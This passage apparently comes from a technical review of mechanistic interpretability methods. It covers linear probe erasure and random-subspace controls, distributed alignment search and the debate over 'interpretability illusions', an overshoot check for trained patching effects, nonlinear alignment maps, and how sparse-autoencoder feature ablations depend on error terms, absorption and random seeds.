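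The size of the reversal is also uncertain. In an appendix, the single-direction drops on Parity are 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer, but in the main text they are 0 to 4.9%. The transformer's drop of 0.945 is far above either figure. Mamba's average drop was only 0.464, with a standard deviation of 0.396, so its case for a reversal is much weaker if 19% is the right baseline.

I think the Parity and S3 results have a more basic problem. In nearly all of these models, the answer first becomes readable after the last layer, where only a normalisation step and the output head remain. The output head is normally linear, so if erasure stops every linear probe from finding the answer, the head will almost certainly fail too. A large drop in performance after erasure at that point is therefore weak evidence about how the network arrived at the answer.

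One run makes this less certain. Removing 23 directions from a Mamba model on Parity reduced a new probe's accuracy to 51.4%, but the model still solved the task as well as before. The normalisation step is nonlinear and may have made the answer readable again, although Jiang's results don't establish this.

The Dyck results are more informative because at least one more layer follows the ablation, three in the transformer and one in the state-space models. In the transformer, removing 32 directions after the first layer caused a drop of 0.829, compared with 0.038 for random directions. The state-space models showed a similar contrast, with drops of 0.56 to 0.67. But erasure was again incomplete, since a new probe still scored well above chance after 100 directions were removed.

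Jiang also fine-tuned two pretrained models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, and removed up to 256 of their 768 dimensions. On Parity, the drops were 0.71 and 0.89, compared with 0.024 and 0.013 for random subspaces. Only 4 of the 16 runs on Parity and Dyck reached chance, so Jiang treats the drops as lower bounds on the effect of complete erasure. That interpretation seems too strong to me, because removing extra directions can also remove other useful information.

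Readability was also a poor guide to which layer mattered. On Dyck, the best layer for probing Mamba-130M was the last, layer 23, where the probe scored 99.0%. Ablating the probe's direction there lowered performance by only 0.7%, while doing the same at layer 19 lowered it by 46.3%. In Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, the layer where the probe scored highest also differed from the layer where ablation had the largest effect. These experiments ablated single directions, so they show where the model is sensitive to losing that direction, not where it needs the variable.

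Even complete erasure only prevents *linear* probes from reading the variable, so the network could still be using it. Lampinen and colleagues give homomorphic encryption as an extreme example of how a system's activity can hide its function. It allows a computer to process encrypted data without decrypting it, so a simple probe might find nothing even though the system is using the variable.

### Matching the random controls

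We would expect removing 100 of 128 directions to do some damage whichever ones we chose. Removing a random subspace of the same dimension controls for this, and the control matters most on Dyck. The transformer's drop of 0.932 there is less decisive than it looks alone, because removing 100 random directions causes a drop of 0.586. The contrast with random directions is much clearer when 32 are removed.

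However, a random subspace doesn't remove any particular signal completely. If we remove k random directions from a d-dimensional state, the part of a signal that remains along its original direction is, on average,

(d − k)/d

of its original strength. For k = 100 and d = 128, that is 22%. A yes-or-no answer can survive this, because a weaker signal still has the right sign. Choosing among eleven bracket depths takes more precision. This probably explains why random subspaces did almost no harm on Parity but a lot on Dyck.

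Two subspaces of the same dimension can also hold very different amounts of variance. In most of Jiang's models, the probe's direction had tens of times as much variance as a typical random direction, so ablating it moved the state much further. To control for this, Jiang drew 10,000 random directions and used the 200 whose variance was closest to the probe direction's. The damage from ablating any one of these never exceeded 0.004. The amount of variance removed therefore doesn't explain the cases where ablating the probe's direction did real damage.

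Sometimes a probe's direction has too little variance for ablating it to be informative. Researchers often rescale each coordinate to have the same variance before training a probe. When they convert the probe's direction back to the original coordinates, the coordinates that barely vary get extra weight. In the fine-tuned Mamba-130M on Parity, the resulting direction had about as much variance as a random one, and ablating it reduced performance by 0.02%. Jiang does not count this as evidence that the direction was unimportant.

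For whole subspaces, Jiang matched the controls only on dimension, so the large drops could partly reflect how far the ablation moved the state. Matching variance as well would help, but it can be difficult when one or two components dominate, as in GPT-2. Any high-variance direction then has to overlap with those components, so the control mostly tests them.

### Readable directions that seem not to matter

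Sharma, Dawes and Raval found in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) that ablating random subspaces did more damage than ablating readable ones. They trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer to predict the next bracket in a Dyck sequence. To close a bracket correctly, the model has to find the most recent one still open. Its states also contained information about the nesting depth and the distance between brackets in the nesting structure. A depth probe's predictions correlated with the true depth at 0.67.

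Removing the depth directions had little effect on accuracy, and in the models trained on harder versions of the task it had none. For distance, the researchers compared the probe's subspace with random ones of the same dimension in a 64-dimensional state:

| Directions removed | Accuracy lost, distance probe | Accuracy lost, random |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000 | 0.197 |
| 4 | 0.006 | 0.301 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.485 |
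| 16 | 0.316 | 0.625 |
| 32 | 0.458 | 0.751 |

Masking the attention from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket reduced accuracy by 0.967, while masking a random connection reduced it by 0.014. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the model relies on the connection between matching brackets, and that depth and distance are readable but not necessary.

This doesn't contradict Jiang's results on Dyck, where the models had to report depth. But Jiang's objection applies here too, because removing a probe's directions once may leave depth and distance readable elsewhere in the state. The random subspaces had the same dimension as the probe's subspace but weren't matched for variance. They also overlap a little with every direction, including those that identify the type of bracket, whereas the probe's subspace may happen to avoid the bracket-type directions. The comparison shows only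 that the model needs the probe's directions less than typical ones, so the model may still use distance.

Another experiment in the paper suggests that the model does use this information. When the researchers removed the probe's directions from the queries and keys in the second layer, attention to the correct opening bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89, depending on how many directions they removed. Timing may explain the difference. They trained the probes on states from the end of the final layer, and their patching experiments showed that the model has already found the opening bracket by then. If they also ablated the residual stream at that point, the ablation came too late to affect the search.

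## Do trained subspaces show the network's own mechanism?

Unlike variance rankings and probes, distributed alignment search (DAS) chooses directions by their effect on the output. It adjusts a subspace until patching it changes the answer as a hypothesis predicts. Patching a subspace chosen this way will usually have a large effect, so the effect alone is weak evidence that the network uses the subspace without patching.

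### How distributed alignment search works

DAS starts from a hypothesis about the algorithm. Take a two-neuron network that answers "true" only if both of its inputs, a and b, are 1. The hypothesis is that it stores a and b as separate variables and then combines them. The search for a goes as follows:

1. Take two inputs, a base such as (0, 1) and a source such as (1, 1).
2. Work out what the algorithm would answer on the base if a had its value from the source. Here a becomes 1, so the answer is "true".
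3. Run the network on both inputs and record its states, h_b and h_s, at one site.
4. Multiply both states by a rotation matrix R, replace the first k coordinates of the base state with those of the source state, and rotate the result back.
5. Run the rest of the network from the new state and compute the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability of the answer from step 2.
6. Repeat this over many pairs and adjust R by gradient descent to lower the loss, leaving the network's own weights fixed.

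If the first k rows of R are the columns of P, step 4 produces h_b + PPᵀ(h_s − h_b), the usual formula for patching a subspace. The score is the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of pairs on which the patched network gives the algorithm's answer. The researcher must choose k in advance, but a variant in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns the size of the subspace along with the rotation.

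In the example from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, the state is (0.94a − 0.34b, 0.34a + 0.94b), and the network answers "true" if the two numbers sum to more than 1.8. Patching the first neuron changes the base state from (−0.34, 0.94) to (0.60, 0.94). The sum is 1.54, so the answer is still "false" and the hypothesis seems to fail. Patching along the direction (0.94, 0.34) instead gives (0.60, 1.28), which sums to 1.88, so the answer becomes "true".

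A harder task was to decide whether two pairs of objects match in the same way, meaning that the objects are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. The hypothesis was that the network first works out whether the objects in each pair are equal. In the first layer of a network 16 neurons wide, DAS reached 100% accuracy, compared with 73% for the best alignment with groups of neurons and 50% for chance. In the third layer, DAS did no better than chance.

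Even a perfect patching score doesn't establish which variable a subspace holds. DAS also found a subspace in BERT that seemed to hold whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal", and patching it gave the predicted answer every time. But a second rotation split this subspace into parts that held the identities of the two words, with an accuracy of up to 98%. BERT had stored the words there, and patching them also transferred the relation between them. The same test failed to split the equality subspace, which makes it more likely that the first network computes equality.

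DAS could not raise the score in small untrained networks, but it could in untrained networks whose hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input. A wide enough layer apparently contains random directions that happen to steer the output.

### An illusion in three neurons

Makelov and colleagues showed how a direction can steer the output without taking part in the normal computation. Their network stores a number x as the state (x, 0, x) and outputs

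y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The first neuron varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, so they call it causally disconnected. The second neuron could change the output but is always zero, so they call it dormant. Only the third neuron carries x to the output.

Now run the network on x = 1 and patch in parts of the state from x = 5:

| Part patched | New state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
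| Second neuron | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First and second neurons | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third neuron | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Direction (1, −1, 0)/√2 | (3, −2, 1) | −3 |
| Whole state | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

Patching the first diagonal works as well as patching the third neuron, even though the diagonal has no component along that neuron. The two states differ along the diagonal only because the first neuron differs. But the patch moves the state along the diagonal, which also raises the second neuron to 2, a value it never has on any input. Patching the other diagonal has the opposite effect, so patching both together leaves the output unchanged.

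Ablation has the same problem. Zeroing the component along the first diagonal turns (1, 0, 1) into (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the output falls from 1 to 0, as if the ablation had removed x. But zeroing the first two neurons leaves the output at 1.

### The illusion in GPT-2

To complete an IOI sentence, GPT-2 small has to track whether the repeated name came first or second. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write this information to the residual stream, and the Name Mover Heads in layers 9 and 10 use it to find the right name. The layer 8 MLP sits between the two groups, but Wang and colleagues found that it contributed little.

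Makelov and colleagues used DAS to train one direction in this MLP's 3,072 neurons and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They patched between prompts that differed only in the order of the names and measured how much the logit difference fell, as a percentage of its original value. A fall of more than 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| Part patched | Fall in logit difference, MLP | Fall in logit difference, residual stream |
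|---|---|---|
| Whole state | −8% | 123.6% |
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Its connected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Its disconnected part | 0% | 13.9% |

Patching the trained MLP direction lowered the logit difference by nearly half, while patching the whole MLP raised it by 8%. The down-projection W₂ turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activations, the disconnected part, have no effect on its output. Every direction in the residual stream can affect some later layer, so there the researchers counted a direction as disconnected if it could not affect where the three main Name Mover Heads attend.

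The table contains two of their tests for the illusion. One compares the trained direction with the whole component, and the other removes the disconnected part and patches what remains. A third test measures how the inputs vary along each part. In the MLP, the disconnected part separated the two name orders much more clearly than the connected part did. They also checked the MLP's output to the stream, which normally reflected the name order only weakly. After the patch, it reflected the order strongly, with the sign reversed.

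The test sentences used new names and templates, so overfitting to particular names does not explain the result. The MLP may not need to have learned anything relevant. When Makelov and colleagues replaced its weights with random matrices, they found a direction with an even stronger effect. They expect such directions in most MLPs that lie between two components communicating through the residual stream. The neurons of such an MLP take the stream as input, so some disconnected direction will usually vary with the signal, and another combination of neurons can write the signal back to it.

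This may also explain why changing one layer's weights can change a model's answer about a fact even when that layer doesn't seem to store the fact, as Hase and colleagues found in 2023. Makelov and colleagues showed that in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, such edits closely resemble an intervention on one direction of the MLP. Without the disconnected part of that direction, the intervention had almost no effect. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the layer stored the fact.

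### Is it really an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They see these effects as facts about distributed representations that a good method should find.

Wu and colleagues' main technical objection is that removing the disconnected part can also reject a good direction. In the three-neuron network, the part of the third neuron's axis that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and they calculate that patching with it keeps only 20% of the effect. That figure assumes the shortened vector stays at its new length. Patching the subspace it spans, as Makelov and colleagues describe, means rescaling it to length one. The patch then adds (0, 1.6, 0.8) to the state and changes the output from 1 to 5, which is the full effect. This contradicts Wu and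 colleagues' claim that rescaling would make the problem worse.

The test doesn't support Makelov and colleagues in this network either. This network has only one output, so the connected part of any direction is a multiple of (0, 2, 1), and the illusory diagonal also passes after rescaling. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the connected part can lie anywhere in a 768-dimensional space.

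A second objection is that nothing in the network's behaviour singles out the original axes. If we rotate the first two neurons by 45 degrees, the network appears to compute x − x + x, with two copies of the input that cancel and a third that remains. The illusory diagonal is now an axis that carries a copy of x. Makelov and colleagues accept this for the toy network. They reply that in a transformer, a rotation that made the illusory direction look natural would have to mix the MLP's neurons with the residual stream, and that evidence from many circuits suggests different components do different jobs.

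The two groups also read the GPT-2 result differently. The MLP patch flipped only 4.2% of the answers, which Wu and colleagues consider a failure to find any structure. They correctly add that a 50% fall in the logit difference can be trivial, since lowering the right answer's probability from 50.5% to 50.25% would produce it. But this model started with an average logit difference of about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1. A 46.7% fall lowers those odds to about 6.5 to 1, which is not a trivial effect for one direction in one component.

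Their objection to the experiment on factual recall is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. A direction can succeed in this setup by making the model repeat the source's answer, even if it doesn't work for other facts.

Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI experiment and flipped 70% of the answers by intervening on the residual stream and 4% by intervening on the MLP, close to the original figures. They disagree with Makelov and colleagues about whether two pathways that cancel on every normal input are part of the mechanism. Makelov and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely to be common. The result with random weights supports them, because it shows that the effect can appear without any learned pathway in the MLP.

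### Trained directions that outdo the whole state

The residual direction in GPT-2 passed the tests for the illusion, but patching it lowered the logit difference by 140.7%, more than the 123.6% from patching the entire residual stream. Under Tanyel and Ayvaz's theorem, patching a subspace can have a larger effect than patching the whole space that contains it. They also investigated how often training finds such subspaces and whether the network or the training objective is responsible.

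They used fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters and 90 tasks from six published sources. They first trained single directions at the readout, the state at the last token after the last block. The output depends on the input only through this state, so patching the whole state changes the output exactly as much as replacing the whole input. They call this change the total effect, T, and measure it in the log odds between the two answers.

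When trained with cross-entropy, the direction had an effect larger than T in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of task and model. Its median effect ranged from 1.64 T to 3.00 T across the models. Only the loss was then changed, with the data and initial directions kept the same. When the direction was trained to minimise the squared distance between its effect and T, the effect ended up a median of 3.0% away from T.

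Cross-entropy overshoots because it keeps falling as the probability of the right answer rises. Suppose that on the source input, the model gives the right answer a probability of 90% and the other answer 10%. Raising the 90% to 99% still lowers the loss, but it more than doubles the log odds, from 2.2 to 4.6. The direction then produces higher log odds than the source input itself does.

Two other explanations for the excess found little support. In some grammar tasks, the noun changed along with its number (for example, from "minister" to "senators"), which might have weakened the whole-state patch. But cross-entropy still exceeded T in all 84 cases when only the number changed. On IOI with two names, the excess also remained with new sentence templates.

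Inside the network, a single state usually carries only part of the effect, so Tanyel and Ayvaz measured the whole-state effect at each site. In the six smallest models, directions trained with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. Much of the excess came from changes in later attention patterns. Holding all of these patterns fixed removed 58% of the total excess but only 10% of the total whole-state effect.

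The loss target mattered here too. When training used squared error with T as the target, the typical direction's effect exceeded the whole-state effect by 0.09 T, similar to the 0.11 T excess with cross-entropy. Using the site's own whole-state effect as the target removed most of the excess.

This is strong evidence that the objective determines the size of a trained effect, but it doesn't show that a direction whose effect is the right size is the one the network uses. In the three-neuron network, the illusory diagonal changes the output by exactly as much as the whole state does, so it would satisfy the corrected objective.

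### A check for reported effects

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose comparing every trained effect with whole-state patching at the same site, which involves no training:

1. Measure the whole-state effect, with a confidence interval. Patch the site both alone and together with one other part of the sentence in the same layer, and use whichever arrangement gives the site the larger effect on the training pairs.
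2. Report the trained effect as a multiple of this reference. If the ratio is reliably above one, attribute the excess to the objective.
3. If the whole-state effect is not reliably above zero, don't treat the trained effect as evidence that the network uses the site.

They also recommend repeating the trained patch with later attention held fixed. The full check takes at most five patched runs per pair of inputs.

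They applied it to Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small Alibaba model, as it evaluated a film review containing the words "sweet" and "cherished". The last row comes from a second sentence, about a doctor. All effects are given as multiples of T.

| Site | Whole state | Trained direction | Trained direction, attention fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
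| Readout | 1.00 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| "I", layer 16 | about 0 | 0.048 | 0.006 |
| "very", layer 12 | about 0 | 0.49 | 0.43 |

The whole-state effect is larger for "sweet" at layer 2 than for "cherished" at layer 10, but a map of the trained effects alone would make "cherished" look more important. The large effect on "very" is unusual, since the median effect was 0.04 T at the 4,300 sites where only the trained direction had a reliable effect.

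The check also weakens a published result. In 2024, Tigges and colleagues reported a sentiment direction in Pythia-1.4B that scored 109.8% on a scale where patching the whole state scores 100%. Retraining the direction from three random starts gave an average of 114.7%, with an interval from 85.0% to 137.4%, so it might not score higher than the whole state.

Whole-state patching is a limited reference because it measures only the net effect of what a site passes on. If two pathways inside a component cancel, patching shows no effect, just as it would if neither existed. The check also considers at most two parts of the sentence at a time, so it can miss an effect that needs three.

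### Nonlinear maps

DAS considers only rotations, but nothing in the underlying theory requires this. A variable could lie along a curve, or in the distance from some point, and a more flexible map might find it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without any limit on the map, the method can align a network with any algorithm that gives the same answers. In their version, an arbitrary invertible function replaces the rotation. The proof rests on five assumptions:

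- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as strings of text can.
- Different inputs always produce different states in every layer.
- In every layer, some state leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to match the steps of the algorithm in order.
- The network solves the task.

The first three make the result intuitive. Since every input leaves a distinct state, the map can recover the input from its state. It can then send each patched combination to a state that produces the answer the algorithm requires, because every answer is reachable. The map then works like a large lookup table, and the network's own computation hardly matters.

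A lookup table may be impossible to learn from limited examples, and Sutter and colleagues describe their proof as a form of extreme overfitting. But their experiments suggest that the problem also arises in practice. On the task with two pairs of objects, rotations worked much worse in the third layer than in the first, as in the original DAS study. With a nonlinear map, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so the variables no longer appeared to be located in particular layers.

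They also tested Pythia models on IOI, to see whether the model stores the order of the names. A nonlinear map reached 100% accuracy in models with random weights, which cannot do the task. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. Rotations came close to a perfect score only once the model had finished training. These scores came from held-out examples, so the nonlinear map had learned something general, but it must have done most of the computation itself rather than finding it in the network.

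Even the nonlinear map stayed at only about 50% when the hypothesis was that the network simply copies the first object and does the rest later. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the map being too small, since the state seemed to contain the object's identity.

One reply is to keep the maps linear. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that no one had yet found a pretrained language model that stores a causal variable nonlinearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do. Rotations, which are linear, are therefore a reasonable starting point, but a search limited to them is unlikely to find variables stored nonlinearly.

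Another reply is to test the alignment more strictly. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) recommends giving each variable a separate part of the network, penalising maps that ignore real causal influences, and changing several variables at once. It acknowledges that these measures reduce the problem but do not eliminate it.

*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps can also mislead, by joining causally unrelated features into one that behaves like the hypothesised variable. With maps that combined a rotation with a more general linear transformation, for example, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Pure rotations were less flexible, but they failed to recover the representation on tasks that needed a more expressive map.

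## What is removed when a dictionary feature is ablated?

Unlike DAS, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can be trained without a starting hypothesis. Researchers train it only to reconstruct recorded activations from a few directions at a time, and work out afterwards what each direction responds to. They often test a direction by removing it from the state, but "removing" can mean two different operations, and the result of each depends on the other directions in the dictionary.

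### How an SAE divides a state

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation x into a long list of coefficients, most of them zero, and a decoder, which turns the coefficients back into an approximation of x. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the result as

x = f₁(x)v₁ + f₂(x)v₂ + … + f_n(x)v_n + b + ε(x)

Each v_i is a learned direction of length one, and f_i(x) is its nonnegative coefficient. A feature is active when its coefficient is above zero. The bias b is the same for every input, and the error term ε(x) is what the rest of the sum does not reproduce. Training keeps the error small while penalising active features or allowing only a fixed number of them.

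Marks and colleagues used 64 directions per dimension in the small model Pythia-70M and eight per dimension in Gemma 2 2B. Because the directions overlap, many sums can produce the same state, so a feature's coefficient depends on how the encoder has learned to divide the state among the directions. In an orthonormal basis, the amount along one direction doesn't depend on the others.

### Coefficients and projections

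Suppose a dictionary has the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the state is twice the first plus the second, or (2.6, 0.8). We can remove the first feature in two ways:

- Setting its coefficient to zero subtracts (2, 0) and leaves (0.6, 0.8), which is exactly the second feature.
- Projecting out its direction, as in the ablation formula used so far, subtracts (2.6, 0) and leaves (0, 0.8).

The projection also removes the 0.6 that belonged to the second feature. Removing the coefficient leaves that 0.6 along the first direction, so a later layer that reads along (1, 0) still picks it up. A layer that reads along (1, −0.75) is unaffected by the second feature. It reads 2 from the original state, 0 after the coefficient is removed and −0.6 after the projection. Which operation removes the feature cleanly therefore depends on the direction that later layers read along.

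The two operations also affect different inputs. If only the second feature is active, the first has no coefficient to remove, but projecting out its direction still turns (0.6, 0.8) into (0, 0.8). SAE studies usually remove the coefficient. For example, *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) subtracts f_i(x)v_i from every token and leaves the rest of the state unchanged.

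Unlike removing coefficients, projecting out directions counts their overlap twice. Suppose the network outputs the first coordinate, 2.6. Removing the two coefficients separately lowers the output by 2 and 0.6, which add up to 2.6. Projecting out the two directions separately lowers it by 2.6 and 1.32, which add up to 3.92.

In a linear network, the coefficient scores therefore add up to the effect of removing all the features together. This can differ from the effect of removing the whole state, because the bias and the error stay in place. The scores add up to the same first-order total in every orthonormal basis, but the total can differ between two dictionaries if their biases or errors differ.

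### Keeping or dropping the error

An experimenter can keep the error term during an ablation, drop it, or treat it as one more component:

- keep: x′ = x − f_i(x)v_i
- drop: x′ = x − ε(x) − f_i(x)v_i
- treat as a component: x′ = x − ε(x), or x with ε(x) replaced by its average

If we keep the reconstruction error and leave every coefficient unchanged, we recover the original activation. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out that dropping the error changes the model before we have ablated anything. The right comparison in that case is a run that also drops the error but ablates nothing. Otherwise, the score will include damage unrelated to the feature.

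Keeping the error has a drawback too, because the model can still use anything the dictionary missed. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that a replacement model with error terms matches the original on a given prompt by construction, so the match is not evidence that the features explain the computation.

How much dropping the error hurts the model depends on the dictionary's size. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small. Dropping the error raised the loss 12.4% as much as mean-ablating the whole state when the SAE had 768 features, and 3.0% as much when it had 98,304. These same increases are only 8.5% and 2.0% of the increase from zero ablation, which hurts the model more than mean ablation does.

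### Are the errors just noise?

In 2024 Wes Gurnee reported that replacing a state in GPT-2 small with its SAE reconstruction changed the model's predictions much more than moving the state equally far in a random direction. Lee and Heimersheim (2024) confirmed this in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* but questioned the comparison, since real activations don't vary equally in all directions. Moving the state the same distance along the difference between two other activations changed the predictions about as much as the reconstruction did, although this varied considerably between layers. SAE errors therefore seem to do about as much damage as other realistic changes of the same size, though that damage can still be large.

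Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that the errors are partly predictable. In Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B, a linear function of the activation explained between 15% and 72% of the error vector's variance, depending on the SAE. Both the predictable and unpredictable parts raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to their size. Engels et al. suggest that the predictable part contains features the SAE hasn't learned yet. In the middle layers, the unpredictable part hardly shrank as dictionaries grew, so larger dictionaries may never remove it.

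Errors can also carry information that later features need. *What is the functional role of SAE errors?* studied prompts such as "The girls that the assistants hate", which Gemma 2 2B has to continue with "go" rather than "goes". The researchers replaced the residual-stream errors on the last token with their averages in all but the last two layers. Faithfulness, measured as before, fell to 0.13. With the errors still averaged, restoring the 25 or so most important features in layers 18 and 19 to their normal values raised it to between 0.75 and 0.85. Without the errors, the model apparently couldn't compute those features properly.

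One reader suggested that later layers fail only because removing the errors puts the state outside its normal range. The researchers replied that patching in errors from a sentence with the other verb form pushed the model towards that form. This suggests that the errors carry some information about the sentence, but both explanations could be partly right.

### Features that are usually off

For a single feature, zero and mean ablation usually give almost the same result, because most features are inactive on most tokens. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 from different random starts. The features that reappeared in nearly every SAE were active on only 0.44% of tokens on average. If such a feature has a coefficient of 10 when active, its mean over all tokens is 0.044, so mean ablation changes 10 to 0.044 instead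 of 0. Resampling from random tokens also gives zero more than 99% of the time.

Mean ablation and zero ablation differ much more when the mean is over prompts from a narrow task. If every prompt has a noun in third place, a feature that always marks that noun with the same strength is constant across the prompts. Replacing it with its mean changes nothing, so mean ablation gives it a score of zero, while zero ablation removes it and may make the model fail. Marks and colleagues wanted mean ablation to work this way because it keeps information about the task and removes information about the particular input.

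Patching between paired prompts also leaves out features that have the same coefficient on both prompts. In the Gemma 2 2B experiments in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, only 10,700 to 31,100 of 425,984 features could get a nonzero score on any one example.

Averaging over all tokens also hides the effects of rare features, much as overall accuracy hid the effect of the bed unit. If removing a feature raises the loss by 1 nat on the tokens where it is active, but it is active on only 0.44% of tokens, the average loss rises by only 0.0044 nats.

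Rarity also makes shortcuts unreliable. To first order, the average effect of zeroing a feature is −E[f·g], where f is its coefficient and g is how strongly the output responds to its direction. It is tempting to use the product of the two averages instead, but this leaves out their covariance. According to *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026), the covariance is larger than the product by a factor of

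|corr(f, g)| · CV(f) · CV(g)

where CV is the standard deviation divided by the size of the mean. For a feature that has a fixed strength on 0.44% of tokens, CV(f) is 15. With CV(g) = 1, a correlation of 0.1 is already enough to make the missing term 1.5 times as large as the estimate.

### Splitting and absorption

When researchers train a larger dictionary, one broad feature often splits into several narrower ones. Leask and colleagues cite a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, that split into separate features for letters, digits and encoded ASCII in a larger SAE. If each covers a third of base64 text, removing one does a third as much damage on average as removing the original feature. The more finely a dictionary splits a feature, the less important each piece looks, even though the network and the concept are the same.

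When a concept is split across several features that are active together, ablating them one at a time can completely hide the concept's effect if the model still answers correctly without any one of them. As with other redundant components, ablating them together shows that the concept matters, but the researcher first has to know which features belong together.

In absorption, a general feature stays inactive on inputs where a more specific feature also represents the general property. *How do SAE circuits fail?* gives the example of a feature for text that starts with E, which may be inactive on "Elephants". Let e be the direction for "starts with E" and u a direction at right angles to it for "elephant", so the state on this word is e + u. A dictionary could use both features, but a single feature pointing along (e + u)/√2 reproduces the state just as well. Training favors the single feature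 because it rewards having fewer active features.

Removing the "starts with E" feature now does nothing on "elephant", because its coefficient is already zero. A later layer can still read the first letter from the "elephant" feature, so we might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the letter on this word. Removing the "elephant" feature instead removes both the word and its first letter. Projecting out e would remove the letter and leave u, so projection is more accurate here than removing a coefficient.

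### Is there a right dictionary?

Leask and colleagues tested whether SAEs find canonical units, meaning a unique and complete set of features that cannot be broken down further. They first added features from larger dictionaries to smaller ones. When they added features from a dictionary of 1,536 to one of 768, those unlike any existing feature (a cosine below 0.7) usually improved the reconstruction, while close matches usually made it worse because they duplicated what was already there. The larger dictionary's feature for "make sure", for example, had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the nearest features in the smaller one, so no single feature in the smaller dictionary would let us test how much GPT-2 relies on "make sure".

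To test whether features can be broken down, researchers trained a second SAE on the feature directions from a dictionary of 49,152 features. It represented each direction using about four of its own 2,304 features. The direction for Einstein, for example, broke down into science, famous people, German and a few less obvious parts, including words that start with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time.

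The second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so many of these breakdowns are incomplete. They show that larger dictionaries contain combinations, but not that GPT-2 itself assembles "Einstein" from those parts. With three colours and three shapes, a small dictionary can use six features, one for each colour and shape, while a larger one may have nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square". Removing "blue square" then removes both a colour and a shape, and the larger dictionary has no feature for blue alone. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the dictionary size that suits the task.

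Even perfect reconstruction would not single out one dictionary. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves this for states that all lie along one direction v. Let u be at right angles to v, and take two features that point at an angle θ on either side of v:

d₁ = cos θ · v + sin θ · u, d₂ = cos θ · v − sin θ · u

The state a·v equals a/(2 cos θ) times the sum of d₁ and d₂, so these features reproduce it exactly at any angle below 90 degrees. At 80 degrees, each coefficient is 2.9a. Removing one feature therefore moves the state by 2.9a, mostly along u, a direction in which the data never varied. Removing both moves it by only a. A dictionary with v as a feature would also reproduce the state exactly, and removing that feature would move the state by a.

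### Changing the random seed

Two dictionaries of the same size, trained on the same data, can contain different features because training starts from random weights. In Gerasimov and colleagues' 96 SAEs, a feature had a close match in another SAE about 75% of the time on average. Most features reappeared in nearly every SAE, while a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

Removing the stable features increased the model's loss much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, even though the larger set should have been active more often in total. The unstable features still occupied a similar subspace in each SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that each SAE divides this subspace along different directions. If so, these features have the same ambiguity as any choice of basis for a subspace.

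Li compared the ablations themselves in the image models DINOv2 and SigLIP. For each setting, Li trained five SAEs from different seeds and matched their features one to one by direction. Li then removed a feature in one run and its match from another SAE in a separate run. A pair passed if the two changes in the model's output differed by at most half the size of the first change.

| Model and layer | Features per SAE | Pairs that passed | Features that passed in all four other SAEs |
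|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% | 8% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | 33% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% | 58% |

Dictionary size seems to matter too. In an earlier trial on layer 11 of DINOv2, only 41% of pairs passed with 6,144 features. But no pair passed when the second SAE had random directions or when Li shuffled the matches, so the agreement isn't a coincidence.

Similar directions were not enough for a pair to pass. In layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 closest matches failed. Li explains this with the difference between what two features add to the state, relative to the first:

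1 + r² − 2rcρ

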